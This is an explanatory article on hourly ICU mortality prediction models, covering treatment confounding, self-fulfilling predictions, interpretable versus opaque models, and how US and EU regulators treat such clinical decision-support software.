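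This problem is probably worse in studies that align patient records by the time of death or discharge, as *Time-Series modeling for predicting mortality risk in intensive care unit patients* (2026) does. Its researchers acknowledge that the model mainly recognises patterns linked to imminent death and doesn't imitate live prediction. In the final hours, staff may be withdrawing treatment from one patient and preparing another to leave, and a model can learn to distinguish these activities.

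One possible remedy is to leave treatments out of the inputs. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing all drugs and interventions hardly lowered the AUROC. *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (2026) describes a model whose predicted risk depends strongly on how much organ support a patient receives. The model still predicted outcomes to a useful degree after the researchers removed the breathing-support variable.

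These results show that the models don't need the treatment variables, but the effects of treatment remain in the other inputs. An oxygen saturation of 97% is reassuring in a patient breathing room air but much less so in one on a ventilator at its highest setting. A model that isn't given the ventilator setting can't distinguish the two cases.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

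*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

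Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pneumonia patients with asthma in the data did die less often than the others. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked well enough to account for the difference. Sending them home because of their low predicted risk would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and decided against using them on patients. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but worried that they couldn't see which other groups, perhaps pregnant women, the networks wrongly rated as safe. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

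Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on 14,199 of the project's patients, of whom 10.9% had died. It again predicted a lower risk for people with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The predicted risk was also lower if nobody had measured blood urea nitrogen, presumably because doctors don't order this test for patients who look healthy.

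The explanation for the asthma rule is plausible, but it came from doctors, not from comparing asthma patients who did and didn't receive intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project, the doctors say only that the pattern was "probably" real and that most of these patients were probably admitted at once. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma often see a doctor sooner. Either explanation would make the low death rate a poor reason for sending someone home.

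An hourly model covers patients who are already in intensive care, so the corresponding danger is discharging them too early. Britsch and colleagues write that a low predicted mortality can serve as a basis for discharge. However, a patient's 48-hour risk may be 2% only because a nurse is adjusting a vasopressor every few minutes. Very few patients in the training data will have moved to an ordinary ward in that condition, so the 2% is a poor guide to the patient's risk there.

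### A normal result at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the timing of laboratory tests predicts survival. They used the records of all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year, and checked which patients were alive three years after that year ended. For each of 272 tests, they compared predictions based on the result with predictions based on when staff ordered the test. All the predictions also used age, sex and race.

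For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved the prediction. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these, or 68%. The white blood cell count shows why:

| White cell count | When staff ordered the test | Alive at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Too low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Too high | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
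| Too low | At least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| Too high | At least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count in the middle of the night, or repeat one within a day, unless they think the patient is ill. The hour of the test does not itself harm patients. It partly reflects whether they are in hospital or attending a clinic, although a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

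The 68% doesn't carry over directly to intensive care, where every patient is an inpatient and a 4 a.m. blood test may be routine. The outcome was also long-term survival, not death within hours or days. The interval between tests is more likely to matter in intensive care, since a second lactate test two hours after the first suggests that a clinician is worried. Agniel and colleagues also cite a study in which acute care patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest.

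An hourly model that tracks the time since the last measurement, as Zheng and colleagues' model does, can pick up such signals without being designed to.

### Using staff behaviour on purpose

According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, *Scientific Reports* published a model in August 2026 that deliberately uses how staff monitor patients as an input. Researchers from four Saudi universities, with colleagues in Malaysia and Turkey, combined the pattern of monitoring with clinical data and changes in vital signs over the first 24 hours. The model predicts whether a patient will start a vasopressor within 72 hours or die in hospital. Its discrimination, presumably the AUROC, was 0.87 in a test on an international database of intensive care records.

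A good argument for this design is that the frequency of measurement gives the model indirect access to what a nurse saw but nobody recorded. An experienced nurse may notice grey skin or laboured breathing, for example, and measure the blood pressure more often as a result. Agniel and colleagues similarly object to treating such effects as noise, and argue that researchers can learn from these effects by modelling them explicitly.

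But the outcome makes the result hard to interpret, because staff decide when to start a vasopressor. A doctor who is worried about a patient's circulation may order extra tests in the morning and start the drug in the evening. A model that links the tests to the drug has predicted the doctor's behaviour, but may add no information about the patient. Okaz gives no accuracy figure for the model without the monitoring data, so it is unclear how much those data contribute.

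The score could also mislead in live use. On an understaffed night, nurses take fewer measurements, which might lower the predicted risk for a patient who needs more attention. If staff respond to a high score by ordering more tests, those tests could raise the next score.

Testing habits also differ between hospitals and change over time. Agniel and colleagues mention Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary tests that has spread to more than a dozen countries. If a hospital joined it and cut its routine blood tests, a model that relies on test frequency could predict lower risks for the hospital's patients even though they were no healthier. The researchers who developed the 2026 model want it tested in several hospitals before anyone uses it clinically.

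Whether monitoring data belong in a score depends partly on who will read the score. A signal that a nurse is worried about a patient could help a consultant covering several units from home, but not the nurse, who already knows this.

### Alerts that repeat the doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 14:00, orders a lactate test and blood cultures, and starts antibiotics. The predicted risk rises at 15:00 and triggers an alert, and the patient dies the next morning. In an evaluation, this would count as a correct alert many hours before death, although the doctor had acted an hour before the alert.

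The effect on the accuracy figures could be large. Suppose 100 patients died and the model raised an alert for 80 of them at least 12 hours beforehand, a sensitivity of 80%. If staff had already responded to the decline in 60 of the 100, and the model caught 58 of those, then it caught only 22 of the 40 patients whose decline staff had not yet noticed, a sensitivity of 55%. The 55% is the relevant figure for a hospital that hopes to find patients its staff would miss.

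To measure this, researchers would have to choose an action that shows clinicians are concerned, such as an unscheduled blood test or the first vasopressor, and score only the predictions made before it. None of the mortality studies described so far reports such a result.

Some researchers instead limit the inputs to an early period. *Application of machine learning prediction models for in-hospital mortality* uses only data from the first 24 hours in the unit, partly to make predictions before later treatments and complications occur, and also to reduce label leakage, where the inputs already reveal the outcome.

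The time limit helps when comfort care begins on day five, but doctors make many of their most important decisions on the first day, including whether to start a ventilator or a vasopressor. The study's inputs also include the SOFA score, which assigns points for vasopressors. A time limit therefore can't replace a test that uses data only up to the moment staff acted.

Such a test would have its own problems. Staff treat every intensive care patient from the first minute, so the researchers would have to justify counting one action as a response and another as routine. The evaluation would also count a useful warning as a false alarm if the model raised an alert before the doctor stepped in and early treatment saved the patient.

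### When the prediction brings about the death

A prediction can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 70 of whom would die even with full treatment. Doctors consider the flagged patients hopeless and withdraw treatment, and all 100 die. Every alert then appears correct, although 30 of the patients would have lived with full treatment.

Suppose also that 45 of the 900 other patients die in any case. For a simple yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can be calculated for three responses to the same alerts:

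| What doctors do for flagged patients | Deaths among the 100 flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Continue full treatment | 70 | 0.79 |
| Withdraw treatment | 100 | 0.84 |
| Add a treatment that saves 20 | 50 | 0.74 |

AUROC is highest for the most harmful response and lowest for the most helpful one. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would keep a score that was causing deaths and might withdraw one that was preventing them.

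The general conditions for this appear in work by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They analyse a model with one yes-or-no feature and a single treatment that a hospital previously gave to everyone or to no one. The hospital then starts to treat only patients above or below a risk threshold. They call the model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises afterwards, and harmful if one group of patients does worse than before. Apart from cases where nothing changes, whether patients benefited depends on the old policy, the new policy and the direction of the AUROC:

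| Earlier policy | New policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |

Withdrawing intensive care from patients with a poor predicted outcome corresponds to the first row. If the treatment helps every group at least somewhat, the AUROC can't fall, however accurate the model was on old records. In the researchers' simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

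Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital that wants to avoid overtreatment stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die earlier, which makes the model's predictions look more accurate.

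Calibration behaves differently. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the old treatment decision for patients of type $x$, $\pi_f(x)$ the new one, and $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ the outcomes with and without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data remains calibrated after its introduction only if, for every type of patient,

$$\pi_0(x) = \pi_f(x) \quad \text{or} \quad p(Y_1 = 1 \mid x) = p(Y_0 = 1 \mid x)$$

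If a mortality score stays calibrated after clinicians start using it, either treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference to outcomes. A score that changes treatment enough to affect outcomes must therefore lose its calibration, whether it helps or harms patients.

In the example, the predicted risk was 70% and the observed death rate was 100%, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. The hospital might easily wrongly conclude that the model underestimates risk, and recalibrate it to predict 100%. The new predictions would then match the outcomes for as long as doctors kept withdrawing treatment.

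The theorem shows that such harm is possible, but doesn't show how common it is in intensive care. Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and they wouldn't stop treatment for 100 patients because of a score. A weaker influence would be harder to detect. If the score led doctors to stop treating ten of the flagged patients, three of whom would otherwise have survived, there would be 73 deaths instead of 70. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

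The retrospective studies of mortality models can't show how often this happens, because no doctor acted on those predictions. VC-MORS is in clinical use, but Lee and colleagues had no data on its effect on deaths. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. Comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces the model gives weaker evidence, since other things in the hospital may have changed at the same time.

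### Decisions already in the training data

The same circle can exist before a hospital installs any model, because doctors make predictions too. Suppose that doctors judged 60 of 100 past patients with a severe brain injury hopeless and withdrew life support, and all 60 died. The other 40 received full treatment, and 20 died. The records show 80 deaths, so a well-calibrated model will predict an 80% risk of death for similar patients.

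A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs to know the risk of death with full treatment, and the records don't contain it. That risk is 80% if all 60 would have died anyway and 20% if none would have. The 50% death rate among the 40 treated patients may not apply to the other 60, because doctors presumably continued treatment where the chances looked better. Narrowing the range requires assumptions about how doctors chose, or data from a hospital that withdraws treatment less readily.

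Lim and colleagues left out everyone with a limit on treatment when they developed iMORS, which avoids some of this distortion. But it also removes many of the patients for whom families and doctors face this decision, so the model may not apply to them.

### What the attribution can show

A faithful attribution can show that a prediction depends on care. If a chart lists a morphine infusion as the main reason for a risk of 90%, a doctor who knows that comfort care has begun can ignore the alert. If the display separates the lactate value from the fact that someone ordered the test, a nurse can see that the score rose because a colleague suspected a problem. A reviewer can also check whether drugs and orders rank among the top reasons across many patients. However, even a model without these inputs can respond to treatment, because treatment changes the vital signs.

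A treatment that does appear is harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues compared attributions for children with sepsis with those for all other children. Five antibiotics were among the inputs that mattered more in sepsis by both of their methods. This fits medical knowledge, but they point out that it may simply reflect how often children with sepsis receive antibiotics. They suggest comparing the attributions with how often staff gave each drug, but leave this to later work.

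No attribution can show whether a patient would have died with different care. For the pneumonia patients, a faithful attribution chart would have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk. That would have described the model correctly, but it would have been dangerous to use in deciding whom to admit. Similarly, two hospitals could have identical records of 100 brain-injured patients, including 60 from whom doctors withdrew life support. With full treatment, all 60 would have died at one hospital, while all 60 would have lived at the other. Training on either hospital's records would produce the same model, with the same predictions and attributions.

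## Would a model simple enough to read solve the problem?

Attribution methods exist because nobody can follow an LSTM or hundreds of boosted trees from input to output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that serious decisions should instead use models whose whole calculation a person can read. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't misdescribe it.

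### Rudin's argument

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models predict better than readable ones, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Her team gained far more by reading the results and finding errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced.

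She also writes that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it. If an explanation is right for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether a particular patient is in the other 10%. This argument is strongest against methods that imitate the model with a simpler one, and weaker against methods that answer narrow questions about it. For example, replacing a doubtful oxygen reading and running the model again correctly shows how that change affects the prediction, even though it leaves most of the model undescribed.

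Her most practical point is that staff know things that aren't in the record. A readable model lets them see that delirium, for example, is not an input, so the predicted risk doesn't account for it. They have to guess how far to adjust the number when the model is opaque.

Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with only a few constraints, and doesn't give a single definition of a readable model. She cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once.

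### Points on a card

Point scores such as APACHE and SAPS are the oldest kind of readable model. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm from Rudin's group that chooses the variables, cut-offs and points automatically. The resulting scores predict death in hospital only once, using data from the first 24 hours in intensive care.

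In the 15-variable score, a 70-year-old gets 7 points for age, 9 for being on a ventilator and 5 for a blood urea nitrogen of 30. Suppose the other variables add 29 points, none of them for metastatic cancer. The total of 50 corresponds to a risk of 12.7%. With metastatic cancer, the patient would get 10 more points and a risk of 29.8%.

Anyone who reads the card can also find the kind of flaw that Pias and colleagues needed thousands of test records to detect. The score gives 9 points if the patient's lowest breathing rate was above 17 and none if it was 9.5 or less, so a patient who drops to six breaths a minute gets no points for it. The algorithm may have learned this because a single low reading is often a brief dip or a measurement error, but a doctor can object to the rule before the hospital installs the score.

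On records from Boston, the 15-variable score had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.795 for SAPS II, and a 40-variable version reached 0.858. On a multi-hospital database not used in training, the 40-variable version scored 0.864, while the best version of APACHE scored 0.873 with 142 variables. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the most accurate models on the Boston data, but they had about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 for the readable scores.

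The algorithm produces many scores of similar accuracy, so that doctors can pick the one that best fits their knowledge. Zhu and colleagues tested how well the scores predict, but not what doctors do with the choice.

### One curve per variable

An additive model has a curve for each variable, and the risk depends on the sum of the values on those curves:

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

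Suppose the constant $\beta_0$ is −3, an age of 70 adds 0.4 and a lactate of 4 adds 0.8. The sum is −1.8, which corresponds to a risk of 14%. Without the 0.8 for lactate, the risk would be 7%. A lactate of 4 adds 0.8 for every patient, whatever their other values.

The disadvantage is that separate curves can't represent effects that depend on a combination of variables. In the earlier example with lactate and a vasopressor, an additive model that predicts the correct risk for patients with neither risk factor and for patients with only one must predict 27% for patients with both, instead of 40%. Developers can fix this by adding a joint function for the pair, but readers then have to be able to interpret that function too.

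*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an additive model built at the University Hospital in Münster. It predicts whether a patient will return to intensive or intermediate care, or die, within three days of leaving intensive care. One of these outcomes followed 891 of 15,589 stays. Only 38 of the 891 were deaths, so the model essentially predicts readmission.

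The researchers derived 1,423 features from the records, such as the median, spread and trend of each measurement over several periods. To make the model readable, they kept 80 curves and five pair functions. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then inspected all 85 in four hours, about three minutes each. They found problems with 33 and removed 18.

Some of the removals were well supported. The team dropped five curves for a blood clotting test after noticing that the hospital had changed how it measured the test in 2019, so the old pattern would not hold for new patients. A chart explaining one patient's risk would probably not have revealed this.

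The team also removed all five pair functions, which were the most important components of the model. The physicians could see the shape of these functions but not what they meant for a patient.

According to the team's comments, members tended to come up with explanations for curves without clear evidence and relied more on the algorithm when a curve was hard to read. Most curves had at least a minor problem. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that reviewers would often disagree about what to remove.

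They measured accuracy mainly with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises the positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. A random ranking would score about 0.06 here.

| Version of the Münster model | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,423 curves | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| 80 curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| 80 curves and 5 pair functions | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 67 curves left after inspection | 0.119 | 0.680 |

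The paper reports that the inspection improved performance on held-out data, but this is true only in comparison with the version that included the pair functions. The 80 curves did at least as well before the inspection. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so the inspection probably had little effect on accuracy.

### Five rules

A rule set sorts patients with if-then statements. Yang, van der Meijden and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups*, used 12,172 admissions at Leiden University Medical Center to develop and test one. It predicts readmission to intensive or medium care within seven days of discharge, which happened to 6.7% of patients. The whole model fits in a small table:

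| If the patient had | Risk of readmission |
|---|---|
| Highest urea at least 12.1, and median breathing rate at least 23.5 in the last 24 hours | 22.3% |
| Longest clotting time at least 43.1 seconds, and average urea at least 16.3 | 19.9% |
| Average white cell count at least 20.8 in the last 24 hours | 16.2% |
| At least 6 potassium tests in the first 24 hours, and no heart or chest surgery before admission | 13.1% |
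| At least 2 platelet tests in the first 24 hours, last urea below 9.2, and heart or chest surgery before admission | 1.9% |
| None of these | 5.9% |

Many older rule programs rank their rules, so a rule applies only if no higher one does. In this program, each rule can be read on its own. If a patient matches two rules, the program pools all past patients who match either and reports how many of them were readmitted.

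This pooling can make a patient appear safer after developing a very high white cell count. The first rule covers 494 past patients and the third covers 464. If few of them match both, the pooled risk is about 19%, so the predicted risk for a patient who already meets the first rule would fall from 22.3% to about 19% when they also meet the third. The training method favours overlapping rules with similar risks, which limits such reversals but doesn't prevent them.

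Two of the rules count blood tests, so they partly reflect what staff did. The researchers also had no data on do-not-resuscitate orders. Patients with such an order may stay on the ward however ill they become, and the model would count them as successful discharges.

The Dutch outlets ICT&health and Skipr reported in August 2026 that the model is not in clinical use, and Yang and colleagues haven't tested it with clinicians. Both outlets also misdescribed the third group, even though the model is short. They said that it consists of patients whose white cell count rises before discharge, and that these patients return more than three times as often as average. The published rule concerns a high average count, not a rise, and the group's 16.2% return rate is about 2.4 times the overall rate.

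### In what sense is the Mannheim model interpretable?

Britsch and colleagues call their 48-hour mortality model interpretable because SHAP can show which features contributed to a prediction. The model isn't readable in Rudin's sense, because it consists of boosted trees that use 131 features on the first day and 248 on later days, when the features also include changes since the day before.

To explain a change in risk, the researchers combine the SHAP values of all features derived from the same measurement and subtract one day's values from the next day's. For one patient who died, the contributions of ventilator pressure and oxygen saturation changed first, then those of blood pressure and lactate. This display may well be useful, but it has the same limits as any other attribution chart. The researchers also tried two linear methods, which would have been easier to read, but chose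 the boosted trees for their higher AUROC.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

| Readable model | Predicts | Its AUROC | Opaque models on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-variable point score, Boston | Death in hospital | 0.858 | Random forest higher |
| Additive model, Münster | Readmission or death within 3 days | 0.680 | Boosted trees 0.665, recurrent network 0.594 |
| Additive model, retrained on Boston data | Readmission or death within 3 days | 0.760 | Boosted trees 0.772 |
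| Five rules, Leiden | Readmission within 7 days | 0.705 | Random forest 0.727, boosted trees 0.752 |

The additive model supports Rudin's claim fairly well. The five-rule model loses more performance, as expected of a model that can give only a handful of different risks. The recurrent network in Münster was a weak baseline, since even SAPS II did slightly better, at 0.607. None of these comparisons involves an hourly mortality model, so they don't show how much performance such a model would lose by being readable.

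*Stop comparing spells* (2026) imagines a choice between two models that predict cardiac arrest. A readable one with five variables detects 75% of arrests, and an opaque one with hundreds detects 85%. The paper first responds that such gaps often exist because developers haven't put enough work into the readable model. That may be true, but it doesn't help a hospital that has to choose now. For every 1,000 arrests, the opaque model would detect 100 more. The benefit of detecting them depends on the number of false alarms and on whether staff can act on the warnings. If a trial showed that the opaque model saved lives, a hospital would find it hard to justify rejecting the model for being unreadable.

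### What reading can't verify

A doctor can check a model's arithmetic by reading it, but not its calibration. SAPS II has been public since 1993, and anyone can add up its points. Yet in the Boston data used by Zhu and colleagues, only about half as many patients died as SAPS II predicted. Their own 15-variable score predicted the number of deaths almost exactly. That score had an advantage because it came from the same database, but its predictions on the multi-hospital data were still within 5% of the observed deaths for both men and women.

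Rules make calibration easy to check. Of the next 100 patients who meet the first Leiden rule, about 22 should return to intensive care. If fewer than 14 or more than 31 did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. A hospital can also check any other model by grouping patients by predicted risk and counting outcomes, so Yang and colleagues overstate the difference when they argue that opaque models are harder to confirm because no two patients have identical data.

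Reading the model also can't establish causes. Just as Caruana and colleagues could see the asthma effect, a doctor can see the 9 points for a ventilator on the card, but needs outside knowledge to interpret them.

Hourly data make a model much harder to read. A model with a curve for each of 44 variables at each of the last 24 hours would have 1,056 curves. At the Münster team's pace, inspecting them would take about 53 hours, and the curves still wouldn't cover combinations of inputs. Developers can replace the hourly values with summaries such as trends and spreads, but the Münster team found those especially difficult to interpret. The logistic regression that Pias and colleagues tested was readable in principle, but trying to foresee its failures would have meant studying 714 weights.

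Even small models can mislead a reader. *No silver bullet* (2023) argues that people who inspect a readable model by hand can't be relied on to find explanations that are both correct and free of irrelevant conditions. For example, a decision tree might check whether the patient is over 70, then whether lactate is above 4, and predict death for high lactate in both age groups. The path for a 75-year-old with high lactate includes age, although age made no difference to the prediction. The paper proposes using software to find the necessary conditions, which is quick for decision trees and ranked lists of rules.

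### Editing a model to fit expectations

Medical knowledge can improve a readable model. Zhu and colleagues' method can force the points for a variable to move in only one direction, so that a lower coma score, for example, never earns fewer points than a higher one. On data from other hospitals, risk scores with these constraints were more accurate than those without. The method can't yet impose a U-shape, which would suit variables that are dangerous at both extremes.

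Deleting a curve because it looks wrong is riskier. In Münster, one curve showed a higher risk when haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) was between about 25% and 28.5%, and a lower risk on either side. The team thought this contradicted medical knowledge, because a lower haematocrit should mean a higher risk. The paper's illustration shows the curve as removed, but its full list of curves marks it as kept.

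The bump may be noise. It may also be a real effect of doctors transfusing patients below 25% but not those just above it, which would be a reason to study the transfusion threshold. The physicians couldn't tell which explanation was right by looking at the curve.

Testing the edited and unedited versions on new patients would help identify noise, but it wouldn't show whether the edit makes the model safer to act on. If patients with asthma keep getting prompt intensive care, a pneumonia model that rates them as low-risk will predict their deaths more accurately than one a doctor has corrected.

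## What do regulators require such a tool to explain?

Suppose a company wants to sell software that predicts mortality for adults in intensive care. Every hour, the software uses vital signs, laboratory results and drug doses from the hospital's electronic record to recalculate each patient's risk of dying within the next 24 hours. When the risk exceeds 20%, it alerts a nurse and lists the five inputs with the largest SHAP attributions. The company advertises the software as a way to decide which patients to reassess first.

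This score would be a medical device in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The company would have to tell users what the score is for, how it performed in tests and where it may fail. None of the three requires the list of attributions. Some of their rules require that staff be able to interpret the output, but the company can choose how to achieve this.

### Four conditions for escaping device law

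In 2016, the US Congress exempted decision-support software from medical device regulation if it meets four conditions. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency applies these conditions. The guidance includes dozens of examples, some very close to the imagined score.

| Condition | Does the imagined score meet it? |
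|---|---|
| The software doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns of measurements | No, because hourly vital signs are a pattern |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as single test results | No, for the same reason |
| It supports or provides recommendations to a clinician, without a specific output or directive | No, because it raises an alert about one patient |
| The clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, and so needn't rely primarily on it | No, if the alert calls for an urgent decision |

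How the FDA classifies a measurement depends largely on how often it is taken. The agency treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Vital signs from separate clinical encounters usually don't count as a pattern, but hourly ones do. In one FDA example, software analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate from a patient's record and alerts a clinician to deterioration. The agency considers that this software fails all four conditions. Repeated blood tests can also form a pattern, as when software uses a day's troponin results to estimate the size of a heart attack.

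Failing one condition is enough to make software a device. The imagined score would therefore be a device even if its explanations were perfect.

### Risk scores and urgent decisions

The FDA has become more lenient towards risk scores, but not towards those that predict mortality every hour in intensive care. Its 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease or condition as a specific output, which failed the third condition. The FDA was worried about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and argued that clinicians who get a single answer are more likely to accept it without considering other information. Alarms for time-critical decisions also failed the third condition, which matters for mortality scores because the rule on risk scores might not have covered them, since death isn't a disease.

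The 2026 version no longer contains the statement about risk scores. A specific output still fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software remains a device in law, and the FDA could change its policy. The guidance includes these pairs of examples:

| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates |
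|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Risk of death during surgery or in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

The last example describes the imagined score almost exactly.

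National Law Review points out that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A doctor can say that only one antibiotic suits a patient, but the test fits risk scores poorly because equally accurate models can give the same patients quite different risks, as van Aken and colleagues found.

Urgency now matters mainly under the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act immediately is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The new guidance, first issued on 6 January, kept some of the older wording about urgency under the third condition, which National Law Review described as a possible oversight. The FDA issued a corrected version on 29 January that deleted a reference to time-critical decisions. Several examples still cite urgency as a reason for failing "Criterion 3 or 4", so the two versions differ less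 in practice than the rewording suggests.

The company could argue that a 24-hour forecast can often wait until the ward round. If it dropped the alert and advertised the score for planning, the score might no longer count as time-critical, because the FDA judges a product by its intended use. The score would still fail the first condition because it uses hourly vital signs. A score calculated once from a few charted values, such as SAPS II, would have a better chance of exemption. But the FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements and doesn't say how many readings a day count as a pattern.

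### What an independent review would take

For software that could still qualify for the exemption, the FDA recommends providing four kinds of information:

- the purpose, the intended users and the intended patients
- the inputs, how staff should obtain them and what quality they need to have
- a plain-language account of the method, the development data and the validation results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values

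This would answer several of the questions that intensive care clinicians raised in interviews, and a SHAP chart provides little of it.

The FDA comes closest to asking for attributions in an example about software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It considers this software a device because the company doesn't adequately disclose the software's inputs, gives too few details about the data used to develop and validate it, and provides nothing that would help a clinician understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

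A list of SHAP values would be one way to show key variables. The FDA also mentions showing how a patient's data match the criteria in a practice guideline or how the patient compares with a reference database. It accepts other approaches as well.

Companies have to provide all this only if they want their product to stay outside device law. The FDA's most detailed advice on explaining a recommendation therefore applies to products it doesn't review, and the maker of the riskier imagined score doesn't have to follow that advice. This is partly reasonable because FDA staff examine the evidence for a device, so the clinician doesn't have to do so alone, but their review doesn't help a nurse check an individual alert.

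### What the company would have to disclose about a device

Companies commonly bring medium-risk devices to the American market through the 510(k) route, by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The most suitable category for the imagined score is probably the "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator". The FDA placed this category in the middle of its three risk classes in *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022). "Adjunctive" means that staff use the output alongside other information and don't base treatment on it alone. Despite the category's name, the FDA has cleared a ward score for death or transfer to intensive care in it, so it could probably clear an intensive care mortality score there too.

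*eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, published by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, contains that ward score's file and the requirements for its category. The score's manufacturer must describe its algorithms fully to the FDA, validate them on independent data, and report their sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. It must also assess the risk that users will misinterpret the output.

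Users are entitled to less information. The labelling must describe what the device measures and displays, the key assumptions in its calculation, how far ahead it predicts the event, its expected performance in all intended patient groups, and the patients in the validation study. These requirements don't include showing how much each input contributed to a single prediction.

The FDA has also agreed on non-binding principles with the Canadian and British regulators, which it publishes as *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA defines transparency there as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic". A company that can't explain how its model reaches an output can therefore still follow the principles.

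### Facts about the model in the health record

Other American rules apply to the electronic record systems in which hospitals run such tools. The federal health IT office, ASTP/ONC, certifies these systems, and its *Decision support interventions* (2025) contains the criterion for predictive tools. The definition of these tools is broad enough to include a mortality score. According to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), it covers any technology that supports decisions by learning relationships from training data and producing a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis.

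The developer of each such tool must make certain facts available to users in plain language, on the screen or through a link. These "source attributes" include the output, the intended use, uses outside the intended scope, and descriptions of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They also include whether the tool uses particular demographic data or information on patients' social circumstances. Source attributes describe the model and are the same for every patient, so they are different from attributions, despite the similar name.

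The duty applies only to tools that the developer supplies as part of its certified record system. If a hospital buys the imagined score from another company and displays the results in its record system, the system's developer doesn't have to provide these facts.

The government has proposed dropping the requirement, which it also calls the "AI model card". Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that the proposed rule, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven others, including the one on decision support. According to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, the revision would apply from the effective date of the final rule, so the existing duties remain in force until then. It is unclear whether the agency has issued a final rule, so a hospital that relies on these disclosures should check, or require them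 in its contract.

### Device classes and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four main classes, in order of increasing risk: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

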